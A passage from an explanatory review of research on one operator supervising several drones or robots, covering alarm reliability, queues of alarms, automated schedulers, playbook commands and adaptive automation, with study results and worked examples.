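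The ordered queues also hid the other alarms until the operator had dealt with the current one or switched off the robot. Operators therefore had less information as well as less choice, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. A display that listed all the alarms but recommended an order might have avoided much of the disadvantage.

People reported more frustration when they saw every alarm than when they used either queue. Having to choose among alarms can be unpleasant even when it leads to more repairs.

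### Letting software choose

Crandall and colleagues computed which robot the operator should help at every moment of a RESCU mission. They divided the mission into eight one-minute periods and grouped the robots' situations into five types, such as "ready to pick up an object" or "taking a poor route". Robots making good progress always had the lowest priority. The other four types could be ranked in 24 ways each minute, which gave 24⁸, or about 110 billion, combinations for the whole mission. A search program tried combinations in a simulation and kept improving the best ones.

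Under the resulting plan, operators would stop sending robots into the maze towards the end of the mission and spend less time adjusting routes in the middle. The simulation predicted that, with eight robots, this would gather about one more object, cut losses by more than half and raise the score by nearly three points.

Twelve new people then tried three versions with eight robots each. In the manual version, they chose robots themselves. In the guided version, the screen highlighted recommended robots, but people could ignore the advice. In the automatic version, they clicked "Next" and the software chose the next robot, although they could temporarily exclude a robot.

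| | Manual | Guided | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the plan | About 50% | About 60% | Over 95% |
| Interaction time compared with manual | – | About 0.6 s longer | About 1.6 s longer |

Scores were lowest in the automatic version, though the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.609). With only 12 people, the study could have missed a moderate benefit or harm, but it showed no sign of the three-point gain.

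The extra 1.6 seconds explains much of the disappointing result. People who hadn't chosen a robot themselves sometimes needed longer to work out what was happening to it. The extra time was about as long as choosing a robot had taken in the earlier experiment, so operators may have spent the time the software saved them on catching up. When Crandall and colleagues put the longer interactions into the simulation, its predictions for the automatic version matched the results.

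Small changes could also make the simulation less accurate. A computer upgrade had made the mouse wheel more sensitive, which cut the time for finding a city from 20 seconds to 15. The researchers had to correct for this before testing the predictions fairly. In a real mission, new software, weather or a different operator could change the timings by much more.

Eight of the 12 people liked the guided version best, and eight liked the automatic version least. They resented being sent to robots they didn't want to help, although they rated their workload lower. Several said the highlighting drew their attention to robots they would otherwise have missed. Crandall and colleagues concluded that software should guide operators' attention rather than dictate it.

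Alerts and recommendations are therefore most useful for problems that an operator would otherwise miss, provided the other vehicles stay in view. Operators lose awareness when software moves them to a vehicle without explaining why or hides what else is waiting. These experiments didn't include emergencies in which only one vehicle mattered and the operator had a few seconds to act. In such an emergency, going straight to the right vehicle might matter more than losing 1.6 seconds of orientation.

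### Planning so that requests don't overlap

Software can also schedule the vehicles so that the operator doesn't have to. Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, considered self-driving cars that need a remote driver at traffic circles. They looked for the closest spacing at which no two cars would be in a circle at once.

The same approach could work for aircraft. Suppose each one needs a minute of attention at take-off and another minute starting four minutes after take-off. If the operator launches A, B, C and D one minute apart, no two need attention at the same time. If the operator launches them two minutes apart, C takes off just as A needs attention again.

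Nickerson and Skiena showed that the problem is NP-complete when vehicles follow different routes, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They argued that a computer could still check all the possibilities for about five vehicles. Delays are a bigger difficulty. If traffic can slow one car and speed up the next, spacing the cars no longer guarantees that their requests won't coincide, unless the cars can pull over and wait. Many aircraft can wait by circling, but this uses fuel or battery power. No schedule can prevent an engine failure from coinciding with a planned request.

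### Commanding groups

An operator who gives one order to a whole group has fewer vehicles to choose among. Goodrich and colleagues distinguish "sequencing", in which the operator attends to vehicles in turn, from a "playbook" style, in which the operator gives a group a goal and the vehicles coordinate among themselves. People sometimes move towards group management without special software. For example, they stationed three robots around a complex maze, which Goodrich and colleagues call a "zone defense".

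In another experiment, 11 people used three robots to hunt three opponents. Two robots had to get close to an opponent at the same time to tag it. Games of Tetris interrupted the hunt at random intervals, during which people could neither see nor command the robots.

Some versions of the software had a command that moved the whole team. When the robots stopped after the move, few people used the command, and it worked poorly during interruptions. More people used it when the robots resumed searching and chasing by themselves. Compared with a similar version without the team command, these robots were near opponents less often while the operator was attending to them, but much more often during interruptions. People also spent more of their time planning, and their plans worked better when they looked away. The result is tentative because so few people took part, but it suggests that a group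 command is most useful if the vehicles can keep working after carrying it out.

Operators also need different information when they command a group. Goodrich and colleagues had 30 people plan routes for three robots that had to reach separate targets at coordinated times while avoiding danger. One display showed the routes on a map. When people adjusted one robot's path on it, the software changed the others to fit. The other three displays showed arrival times, the danger to each robot, or both on a graph.

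People were faster with the map when some areas were off limits, but overall they found it significantly harder to use and chose more dangerous plans with it. They could see exactly where each robot would go, but they had to try one path after another to compare the risk to the whole team. With the graph, they could compare arrival times directly and leave the paths to the software.

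## What happens when a vehicle fails or its automation is wrong?

Aircraft C's engine may start to overheat while the operator is studying a picture from aircraft B. The operator's next task depends on what goes wrong and whether the software reports it.

| Event | What the operator sees | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| C fails and an alarm sounds | A warning about C | Leave B and deal with C |
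| C fails silently | A needle on C's temperature gauge moving into the red | Notice the needle unprompted |
| The alerting system is wrong | No warning although C is overheating, or a warning although C is fine | Decide how far to trust the alarm |
| The planner is wrong | A proposed route that takes C into closed airspace | Spot the mistake before C follows the route |

Much of the evidence on failures and alarms comes from experiments at the University of Illinois in the 2000s.

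### Failures with and without an alarm

The US Army planned to have one person do the work of both a drone's pilot and its camera operator, and eventually do both jobs for several aircraft. Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003), in *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, tested 36 student pilots in a simulation of this job. Each pilot flew one mission with a single aircraft and one with two, with each aircraft shown on its own monitor.

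The pilots flew to ten sites and reported on the tanks and helicopters around a building. On the way they searched for camouflaged bunkers and watched four gauges per aircraft. When a gauge moved into the red, the pilot had about 30 seconds to press a button before the gauge reset. After pressing the button, the pilot identified the failed system and typed in the aircraft's position.

One group of 12 steered by hand and had silent gauges. Another also steered by hand, but heard an alarm for each failure and heard the flight instructions instead of reading them. The last group had an autopilot and silent gauges.

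| | Silent gauges | Alarms | Autopilot, silent gauges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, one aircraft | 85% | 92% | 93% |
| Failures detected, two aircraft | 73% | 98% | 83% |
| Time to detect, one aircraft | 7.2 s | 3.6 s | 8.3 s |
| Time to detect, two aircraft | 10.9 s | 3.9 s | 11.2 s |
| Bunkers found, one aircraft | 57% | 45% | 92% |
| Bunkers found, two aircraft | 40% | 28% | 79% |

Adding a second aircraft slowed pilots' detection of failures by three or four seconds when the gauges were silent, but hardly at all when there were alarms. The alarms only helped pilots notice a failure. Identifying and reporting it took 9 to 12 seconds in every group.

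Pilots with alarms found fewer bunkers than pilots with silent gauges, though the difference was not statistically significant. The autopilot helped pilots find many more, partly because it flew straight to each site, so every bunker on the way came into view. Even among bunkers that appeared on camera, pilots with two aircraft found 79% with the autopilot and 52% when steering by hand. But the autopilot did not make them any quicker to notice a silent failure.

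Wickens and colleagues also looked at cases where one aircraft had a failure while the pilot was inspecting a target from the other. Pilots who steered by hand with silent gauges took two to three times as long to finish both jobs as they would have if they could do both at once without interference. Pilots with alarms finished sooner than if they had done one job after the other. There were too few of these cases for a statistical test.

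In an earlier experiment by Wickens and Dixon, alarms did not help pilots who were absorbed in inspecting a target. This problem largely disappeared in the 2003 experiment, which offered prizes of $10 and $5 to the best pilots in each group of six. Wickens and colleagues concluded that pilots may ignore an alarm partly by choice. But these were two separate experiments, so something other than the prizes could explain the change.

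### A false position on the map

An alarm can report only faults that the software can detect. During the false-signal attacks simulated in RESCHU-SA, every gauge may read normal, so the operator has to check for a mismatch between the camera picture and the map. For example, the map may put the aircraft over a river while the camera shows a car park.

If each of these comparisons takes ten seconds, an operator who checks five aircraft every two minutes would spend 50 of every 120 seconds, or 42% of the time, on checking. Checking every five minutes would take 17% of the time, but an aircraft flying at 70 knots, the speed in the Illinois simulation, would cover almost 11 kilometres between checks.

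The comparison is also easier over a town than over open water, where the true and false positions may look the same. Software could reduce the work by flagging aircraft with suspicious signals, but the operator would then have to decide whether to believe the flags.

### Alarms that are sometimes wrong

A more sensitive alarm misses fewer faults but sounds more often when nothing is wrong. Designers usually prefer false alarms to missed faults.

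Following work by Meyer in 2001, researchers distinguish two ways in which operators depend on an alarm, reliance and compliance. Operators who rely on an alarm fully don't look at the gauges it monitors while it is silent, and give their attention to other work. Operators who comply fully leave that work and check the gauges as soon as the alarm sounds. In theory, missed failures should reduce reliance, because silence no longer means that all is well, and false alarms should reduce compliance.

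In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tested this by tracking pilots' eyes. Thirty-nine student pilots did much the same job as before, with one aircraft and ten gauge failures each. One group had no alarm, another had a perfect one, and the other two had alarms that made four errors each. One of these imperfect alarms gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other missed three failures and gave one false alarm. The researchers called both imperfect alarms 60% reliable and told the pilots which kind of error to expect.

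| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time when busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Bunkers found when not busy | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Share of time looking at gauges when not busy | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |

Pilots who were busy inspecting a target when the gauge failed detected far fewer failures with an imperfect alarm than with none. When pilots were not busy, every group detected every failure, and those with any kind of alarm responded faster than those without one.

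The pilots' eye movements mostly fitted the theory. Pilots whose alarm missed failures looked at the gauges more than pilots with no alarm did, and there was weak evidence that they found fewer bunkers. When their alarm sounded, they looked at the gauges within four seconds, as quickly as pilots with a perfect alarm.

Pilots who received frequent false alarms took 16 seconds to look. They then studied the gauges for about another seven seconds before responding, by which time an engine could have failed completely in a real emergency.

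Each of these pilots had only one aircraft, so the experiment used the bunker search to measure the effect on other work. With several aircraft, an alarm that misses faults would probably take attention away from the healthy ones, because the operator would have to keep checking every gauge. Frequent false alarms would interrupt the operator more often. If each aircraft raised one false alarm an hour, an operator with ten aircraft would get one every six minutes on average.

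### Are false alarms worse than misses?

In the eye-tracking experiment, people with frequent false alarms looked at the gauges twice as much as people with a perfect alarm. This conflicts with the theory, which implies that false alarms should do no harm while the alarm is silent. If an alarm never misses a fault, the operator can safely ignore the gauges until it sounds.

*Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) compared false alarms and misses in two experiments with a simulated aircraft. More misses reduced only reliance, while more false alarms seemed to reduce both reliance and compliance. The evidence on reliance was weak, because a pilot typically met only two or three errors of one kind and the measures of the pilots' other work were not very sensitive.

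Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, therefore designed a simpler test with many more errors. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching for failures on a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. There were 80 trials, half of them with a failure. Two of the alarms were right in 48 trials, or 60%, but they made opposite errors:

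| | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|
| Times the alarm sounded | 72 | 8 |
| Times it was right when it sounded | 40 (56%) | 8 (100%) |
| Times it stayed silent | 8 | 72 |
| Times it was right when silent | 8 (100%) | 40 (56%) |

The first alarm never missed a failure, so participants who had it didn't need to check the gauge while it was silent. But their joystick error before any failure or false alarm in a trial averaged 243, compared with 182 for participants whose alarm missed failures and roughly 100 to 130 for those with a perfect alarm or none. The same pattern appeared in trials where the alarm stayed silent throughout, so participants with the first alarm were still watching the gauge when they didn't need to.

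False alarms also slowed responses to correct ones. Participants used to false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a correct alarm and were worse at telling failures from normal readings, while those whose alarm only ever missed failures took 0.37 seconds. The difference in joystick error between 243 and 182 could have been due to chance, so the clearest harm from false alarms was to the gauge task.

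Dixon and colleagues suggested several reasons why false alarms might reduce reliance too. People may notice false alarms more than misses and conclude that the whole system is bad. The alarm also sounded far more often in that group, which was distracting. People may also have checked the gauge in advance to judge the next alarm more quickly, although their slow responses suggest that this didn't work.

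Levinthal and Wickens extended this research in 2005 to people supervising two or four aircraft with imperfect automation. Dixon and colleagues report that the 2005 study found similar effects, with false alarms disrupting other work at least as much as misses did.

More recent research supports part of the original theory. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined earlier experiments and found that people accepted alarms more often when alarms were more often right, and that the same was true of silence. In Schuler's own experiment, with 25 people in each of five conditions, participants adjusted separately to how often each was right. This result is hard to reconcile with the finding that false alarms make people distrust silence. A designer who expects many false alarms would be wise to test how often people check the gauges when the alarm is silent, instead of assuming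 they will ignore the gauges.

### Where the 70% figure comes from

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined results from earlier experiments and estimated that an aid has to be about 70% reliable before it is better than no aid. This figure is unrelated to the 70% ceiling on utilization.

*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) describes how Wickens and Dixon chose the 16 studies. Each study had to compare an imperfect aid with no aid and report enough detail to calculate how often the aid was right. Participants had to have access to the same raw information as the aid, such as the gauges behind an alarm, and know that the aid could be wrong.

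The threshold is the point where the benefit of the aid falls to zero. Suppose an aid that is 90% reliable raises people's scores by 10 points, and one that is 60% reliable lowers them by 5. A straight line between these results crosses zero at 70%:

threshold = 60 + 30 × 5 ÷ (5 + 10) = 70

Experimental results don't fall exactly on a line, so any estimate of the threshold is uncertain. Rein and colleagues, who called the 2007 analysis informal, did a more rigorous one for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They estimated the threshold at 65% from 12 studies, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 72%. These studies therefore don't show whether an aid that is 50% reliable helps or harms performance on average. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, a later laboratory study by Bartlett and McCarley, is broadly consistent with both estimates. Aids that were 85% or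 96% reliable improved people's performance, but one that was 60% reliable did not.

The threshold also varies with how busy the pilot is. In the eye-tracking experiment, the 60% reliable alarms helped pilots respond faster when they had little else to do, but made them miss failures when they were busy. The threshold must therefore have been below 60% at low workload and above 60% at high workload.

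An alarm's measured reliability also depends on what researchers count. The Illinois researchers set four errors against ten failures, which gave a reliability of 60%. They left out the long periods when nothing was wrong and the alarm was correctly silent. Including those periods would have made the figure much higher.

Rein and colleagues had this problem with software that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are likely to come too close. The software's predictions stayed the same, but its reliability was above their confidence interval for the threshold when they counted many cases where it correctly gave no warning, and below the interval when they counted none.

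Suppose an engine alarm makes 1,000 checks, and the engine has a fault in ten of them. The alarm catches all ten faults but also sounds in 50 of the other 990 checks:

reliability = (10 + 940) ÷ 1,000 = 95%

share of alarms that are real = 10 ÷ (10 + 50) = 17%

This alarm's reliability is well above the 70% threshold, but five out of six of its warnings are false. An alarm that never sounded would be 99% reliable by the same measure. For rare faults, a designer learns more from the share of alarms that are real and the share of faults that the alarm catches. Rein and colleagues looked for a threshold based on the share of alarms that are real, but their data varied too much to find one.

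### Bad recommendations

A false alarm wastes time, but an operator who checks the gauges can usually see that nothing is wrong. A bad recommendation can be harder to recognize because the operator may have to solve the whole problem again to check it. If software proposes a northern detour for C, the operator has to look at the closed airspace, the fuel, the deadline and the other aircraft's routes. The software saves little work for an operator who checks every recommendation this way.

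In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Chen, Barnes and Kenny had people manage four simulated ground robots with help from RoboLeader, a program that suggested changes to the robots' plans as events unfolded. RoboLeader was either 60% or 90% reliable, and its errors were either mostly false alarms or mostly misses. The type of error affected how well people found targets, edited routes and kept track of the situation, so an unreliable planner can affect an operator's other work as well as the route being changed.

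One possible remedy is for the software to explain its decisions. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) applies this idea to DroneResponse, a system for search missions with several small drones. The drones can change their own behaviour. For example, a drone that detects mist flies lower and slower so its camera can still pick out people on the ground. The operator's screen shows the event, the drone's response and the reason for it.

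In an early exercise, 26 students watched recordings of simulated missions and described what they thought was happening. Some of the drones were wrong, including one that mistook a ball for a person and started tracking it. When several events happened at once, 83% of the students couldn't understand or check them all. The exercise didn't include a version without explanations, so it doesn't show whether they helped or hindered understanding.

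The researchers then put the relevant video frames inside the explanation, so that the operator could check the drone's judgment without searching the screen. If a drone mistook a ball for a person, the operator would see the ball beside the statement that it was a person. They also showed the full explanation only when the drone's confidence in its decision fell below a set level. Otherwise, a coloured border signalled that the drone was acting on its own.

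This reduces the amount of text, but it works only if the drone's confidence is lower when it is wrong. If it identifies the ball as a person with 95% confidence, the operator sees only the border. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also recommend giving priority to explanations of behaviour that could endanger the mission, which may be a safer rule. A drone that leaves its search area to follow someone should probably show an explanation however high its confidence is.

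### Why rare failures are hard to study

The Illinois pilots dealt with several failures in each mission. The researchers had interviewed experts on the Army's Hunter and Shadow drones and considered frequent failures plausible for such aircraft. An operator of more reliable aircraft might go months without a failure. The most realistic experiment for those aircraft would give each participant a single silent failure, late in a long, uneventful session.

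Suppose 20 people take part and 15 of them notice the failure, a detection rate of 75%. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 20) = 0.75 ± 0.19

The true detection rate could be from 56% to 94%, or from 51% to 91% by a method that is more exact for small samples. The experiment therefore can't show whether operators using the display miss half of all silent failures or one in ten.

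Even if all 20 people noticed the failure, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. An experimenter would need about 290 participants to estimate a rate near 75% to within five percentage points. If people notice 75% of failures with one display and 90% with another, an experimenter needs about 100 people per display to have an 80% chance of finding the difference.

Giving 20 people ten failures each would produce 200 observations, but these would be much less informative than observations of 200 people with one failure each. Some people are more watchful than others, so one person's results tend to be alike. Participants also know what to look for after the first failure. An experimenter can reduce this problem by analyzing each person's first failure separately, but that leaves only 20 observations.

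Reaction times are easier to study because each person who notices provides a measurement in seconds, not just a record that they noticed. But the average leaves out everyone who never noticed, as with the response times in ALOA.

### Handing a failing aircraft to someone else

When one aircraft is in trouble, its operator must still attend to the others. NASA's Langley Research Center plans to hand the "unhealthy" aircraft to another operator, who can then concentrate on it. The m:N Working Group's *Meeting Summary* (2025) describes a presentation of this approach by NASA engineer Mike Politowicz. The group's members, from government, industry and universities, want to make it easier for operators to share fleets of aircraft. In Langley's approach, the decision to hand over an aircraft depends partly on whether a task can be done quickly or needs sustained attention.

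Suppose an operator has eight aircraft, each of which needs 30 seconds of attention every five minutes. One develops a fault that takes ten minutes to resolve. During that time, the other seven will need help 14 times, for a total of seven minutes. An operator who kept control of all eight would have 17 minutes of work to do in ten minutes.

The operator could also keep the failing aircraft, whose history they already know, and hand over the seven healthy ones, but that would take seven handovers instead of one. Handing over the failing aircraft is simpler, but the new operator has to learn what has gone wrong while the failure is still developing. If C has ten minutes of fuel left and the briefing takes two, the briefing uses a fifth of the remaining time before the new operator can act.

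A team also needs someone with time to spare. If each of four operators is busy 70% of the time, none of them can take over a failing aircraft without neglecting other aircraft. The team could keep a fifth person free for emergencies, which would reduce the number of aircraft per person. One spare operator may not be enough if a storm or radio failure affects several aircraft at once.

Chris Lyman of the US Army told the same meeting that a military handover also requires checking that the new person is authorized to control the aircraft and that nobody has compromised the system. Lyman raised the problems of handing aircraft to soldiers who are busy with other jobs, and of working with limited communications and inconsistent status updates.

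## Does more automation let one person handle more aircraft?

An aircraft that can manage alone for longer should leave its operator more time for others. The basic fan-out formula makes the same prediction. With a neglect time of 180 seconds and an interaction time of 60 seconds, one person can handle four aircraft. If a better autopilot doubles the neglect time, the number rises to seven:

FO = 360 ÷ 60 + 1 = 7

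This assumes that the autopilot changes nothing else. But an operator who has left an aircraft alone for six minutes instead of three may need longer to work out what it has been doing. If each interaction now takes 90 seconds, fan-out drops to five. Suppose the software also asks the operator to approve two proposals during those six minutes, at 15 seconds each. Each aircraft then takes up 120 seconds of attention in every 450:

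FO = 450 ÷ 120 = 3.75

On these invented figures, the operator could handle slightly fewer of the smarter aircraft than of the simpler ones.

### Manual control, consent and exception

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had people search for targets with one, two or four simulated aircraft. The participants did the work by hand, approved the software's proposals (management by consent), or had a limited time to veto them (management by exception). The reliability of the software's advice also varied between conditions.

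*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* reports that people did best with management by consent, which also produced the highest ratings for situation awareness and trust. The formula instead predicts the best results from management by exception, which should free the most time. When the software was less reliable, trust fell as the number of aircraft grew, but it was higher when people took an active part in planning. Management by consent probably worked better because people who have to approve a proposal at least look at it.

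The advantage of consent may not be robust. Cummings and Mitchell report that a follow-up experiment by Ruff and colleagues found no difference between the levels of automation. *Automation Architecture* nevertheless cites both experiments in favour of consent. Cummings and Mitchell also point out that the experiments assigned one level of automation to the whole job. The experiments therefore can't show whether consent helps with navigation, the mission itself, or both.

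### Comparing nine experiments

In *Automation Architecture*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues listed the largest number of vehicles that one person controlled effectively in each of nine experimental conditions. They estimated the level of automation separately for navigation and the mission. Software kept the vehicles stable in every case.

| Job | Navigation | Mission | Most vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
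| Reconnaissance without aids | By hand | By hand | 1 |
| Reconnaissance with an autopilot | Consent | By hand | 2 |
| Reconnaissance with alarms | By hand | Consent | 2 |
| Target search (Ruff and colleagues) | Consent or exception | Consent | 4 |
| Combat aircraft | Consent | Consent | 4 |
| Attacks on air defences (MAUVE) | Consent | Options or consent | 5 |
| Flying munitions that search for targets | Automatic | Consent or exception | 8 |
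| Air traffic control | Exception | – | 11 |
| Cruise missiles | Automatic | Consent | 12 |

The number of aircraft reported per operator rises with automation, especially automation of navigation, but several of the reported figures aren't measured limits. Ruff and colleagues never gave anyone more than four aircraft. Everyone in the MAUVE experiment supervised four, and the figure of five came from a computer model. When the model included fuel, missed targets and delays, the best number was between two and four.

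The jobs also differ. A cruise missile flies fast and doesn't come back, so the operator has little time for more than choosing its target. Air traffic controllers can handle 11 aircraft partly because each has a pilot. The table therefore can't show how many more aircraft a person could supervise if only the automation changed. Cummings and colleagues said they had assigned the levels afterwards and weren't claiming a maximum number of aircraft for any level.

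The designers of the combat aircraft simulator tested four, six and eight aircraft and settled on four. With more automation, operators attacked more things that weren't targets. They had got used to proposals being correct and accepted them too readily.

### Better displays and camera tools

Porat and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by improving one control station step by step. Five experienced operators first checked the health of five aircraft by comparing numbers on the screen with a paper list. They took five minutes per aircraft and couldn't imagine adding a sixth aircraft.

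The researchers then had the software mark each reading as normal, a warning or a fault, and displayed all the aircraft at once. The time per aircraft fell to two minutes, and operators noticed most faults within about five seconds. A later version showed each aircraft as a single icon on the map and alerted operators when an aircraft left its route. With this version, operators managed 15 to 17 aircraft. They could handle more because each aircraft took less time to check, although the aircraft were no more autonomous.

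Adding graphs of past readings lowered the number of aircraft one operator could supervise to about ten, because operators spent more time investigating faults. But the graphs helped them find the source of a fault in under five minutes in 95% of cases, compared with an average of 13 minutes before. That might be a good trade for a fleet with few faults.

Camera work was much harder to scale up. Ten operators tried to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline with three aircraft, and seven gave up before the end. In a later study, Porat and colleagues provided tools that made a camera automatically follow a drawn pattern or revisit a list of points. These tools lengthen neglect time, because the camera keeps doing useful work while the operator looks elsewhere. With two aircraft, the tools cut the time one operator needed to get the mission running smoothly from six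 minutes to two. With three, operators missed only 3% of the vehicles entering or leaving a building, but this task was simpler than the one seven operators had abandoned, so the improvement can't be credited to the tools alone. With four aircraft, some operators felt lost and ignored one.

### Calling a play

A designer can let the operator give one order to several aircraft, rather than make each aircraft more independent. Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002), in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, took the idea from sport, where a coach calls a play by name and each player already knows what to do. The coach can also change a detail without explaining the whole play again.

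Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, argue that the operator and the software need to share a model of the task. The model divides a large task into smaller ones. "Search the coast", for example, could be divided into flying there, splitting up the area, searching each part and reporting what turns up. The operator can give orders at any of these levels. One operator might just order aircraft A, B and C to search the coast. Another might also assign A to the harbour and set a minimum height, leaving the software to plan the rest.

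Suppose the operator needs 40 seconds to draw a route for each of three aircraft, or 120 seconds in total. If the operator uses the play instead, calling it takes 10 seconds, setting two details takes 20, and checking the resulting plan takes 30, for a total of 60 seconds, half the time. But if the plan is so complicated that checking it takes 90 seconds, the total is again 120 seconds and the play saves no time.

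Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, tested plays in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents.

In the first of three experiments, plays helped people win more often and finish faster when they couldn't predict whether the opponents would attack or defend. In the second, people did better with both plays and manual waypoints than with only one, though they rated their workload slightly higher. Manual control probably helped when no play quite suited the situation.

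The third experiment compared eight interfaces, which differed in how detailed the orders could be and whether they could go to one robot or several. Having more ways to give orders helped people with four robots, but not with eight. Choosing how to give an order takes time, and people with eight robots may have had none to spare. So the experiments support plays as a way to supervise a small team better, but give less reason to expect that flexible control will let one person supervise a larger one.

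In the Air Force Research Laboratory's IMPACT system, an operator defending a base can call a play to get a closer look at a gate. The software then chooses a vehicle and a route, which the operator can change. Porat and colleagues describe a related study by Calhoun and colleagues in which pilots could switch among four modes, from manual control to plays. The approach looked promising, but the pilots wanted to combine several modes within a single task.

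In another experiment by Calhoun and colleagues, operators assigned sensor jobs to aircraft and then planned the routes. They did better on both tasks when the two had the same level of automation. A designer who automates routing but leaves assignment manual may therefore lose part of the benefit of automation, because operators can lose track of what the software is doing.

Plays don't remove the need to look at individual aircraft. In *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018) studied Playbook delegation and camera tools and found that controlling several aircraft still raised workload considerably and reduced situation awareness and efficiency.

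### Help that switches on when performance drops

Fixed automation gives the same help in quiet and busy periods. Adaptive automation turns help on or off by itself. It can respond to mission events, the operator's performance, or body signals such as heart rate. It can also use a model that predicts when the operator will struggle.

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, used the operator's performance to trigger automation. Sixteen people each supervised one aircraft and one ground robot in five-minute missions. They had six seconds to identify each of 20 targets seen from the aircraft. Each of the seven times the robot stopped, they had to look through its camera and tell it to continue or take another route. They also listened for their call sign on the radio and answered questions about the mission.

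Eight times per mission, an icon that the participant had already identified moved on the map, and participants pressed the space bar if they noticed. In an earlier experiment with 16 other people, participants noticed 35% of these changes while they were working with the aircraft and 13% when the robot's status bar flashed at the same moment. An alert about one vehicle can therefore make an operator miss a change elsewhere.

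After four of the eight changes, the software counted how many the participant had noticed. In the adaptive condition, it started identifying the aircraft's targets automatically if the score fell short of a 50% threshold. In the fixed condition, this help came on halfway through for everyone, and in the manual condition it never came on. These are the results, with map changes and questions taken from the second half of each mission:

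| | Manual | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of help were clearly better than none. Adaptive help was significantly better than fixed help for noticing changes and for workload, but not for answering questions. In one place, the paper reports a 54% improvement in noticing changes, but its figures work out to about 35%.

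In the adaptive condition, the help came on in 60 of the 64 missions (four per participant). In the missions with the harder radio task, it came on for everyone, at the same point as in the fixed condition. Parasuraman and colleagues argue that adaptive help works better because only people who need it get it, but that can't explain much of the difference between these two conditions, because nearly everyone got the same help at the same time in both.

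The trigger was also crude because it relied on only four changes, so noticing or missing one by chance moved the score by 25 percentage points. A real system could collect more observations before deciding, but a struggling operator would then wait longer for help.

Nobody in this experiment supervised more than two vehicles, so the experiment doesn't show that adaptive help would let one person supervise a third. The 2026 STAR-SKY pilot study has the same limitation, with one pilot and one drone.

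### Planning with an automated scheduler

As a fleet grows, assigning jobs to vehicles becomes a hard calculation. Software does this faster than people, but it accounts only for the factors its designers included. In the OPS-USERS testbed, the vehicles use algorithms to divide the tasks among themselves, and the operator guides the resulting schedule. If the operator adds a search, the new schedule might delay work on another target, and the operator has to judge whether the search is worth the delay.

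Cummings, How and colleagues tested whether the scheduler performs better with human guidance than alone in *The Impact of Human-Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*. Guidance improved performance by up to 50% in a mission to search for, track and destroy targets, but it did not significantly improve performance on tasks that depended on fast and precise calculation. People seem to help most when they decide where to search.

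The software also has to decide how often to show the operator a new schedule. Cummings, Clare and Hart, in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, prompted people to consider one every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. If each review takes ten seconds, the prompts alone would use these shares of the operator's time:

| Time between prompts | Share of time spent on reviews |
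|---|---|
| 30 s | 33% |
| 45 s | 22% |
| 120 s | 8% |

More frequent replanning raised workload and lowered the whole system's performance. People who ignored prompts to replan and followed their own schedule also did worse. Replanning too often may have caused their poor results, but people already struggling may also have been more likely to ignore the prompts. Participants who played video games tended to work with the scheduler more and to perform better.

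One possible solution is to let operators set the pace. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, started people at one of three prompt rates and let them change it, which most did. This shows that people wanted different rates. It doesn't show that they chose good ones, since an overloaded operator might reduce the prompts when the schedule most needs attention.

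Operators also have to judge how far to trust the scheduler, because they waste time redoing its work if they trust it too little and accept poor schedules if they trust it too much. In *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare (2013) built a computer model in which trust, workload and performance affect one another during a mission, then tested its predictions with people. Frequent video game players tended to trust the scheduler too much. When Clare encouraged some of them beforehand to be more sceptical, they performed 10% better than players encouraged to trust it.

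This complicates the earlier finding that video game players did better because they worked with the scheduler. Working with it seems to help until the operator stops checking it. The right amount of checking depends on how often the scheduler is wrong, so the training that helped these players might harm people who use a better scheduler.

Losing trust in one vehicle can also make an operator trust the others less. If C behaves strangely and the operator stops trusting A, B and D as well, they will spend more time watching those three, which shortens their neglect time. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes a simulation in which experienced pilots monitored four drones for errors and chose one for a strike. An unreliable drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the others. These pilots were used to judging aircraft individually, and people with less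 experience might not do so.

### Showing the planner's reasons

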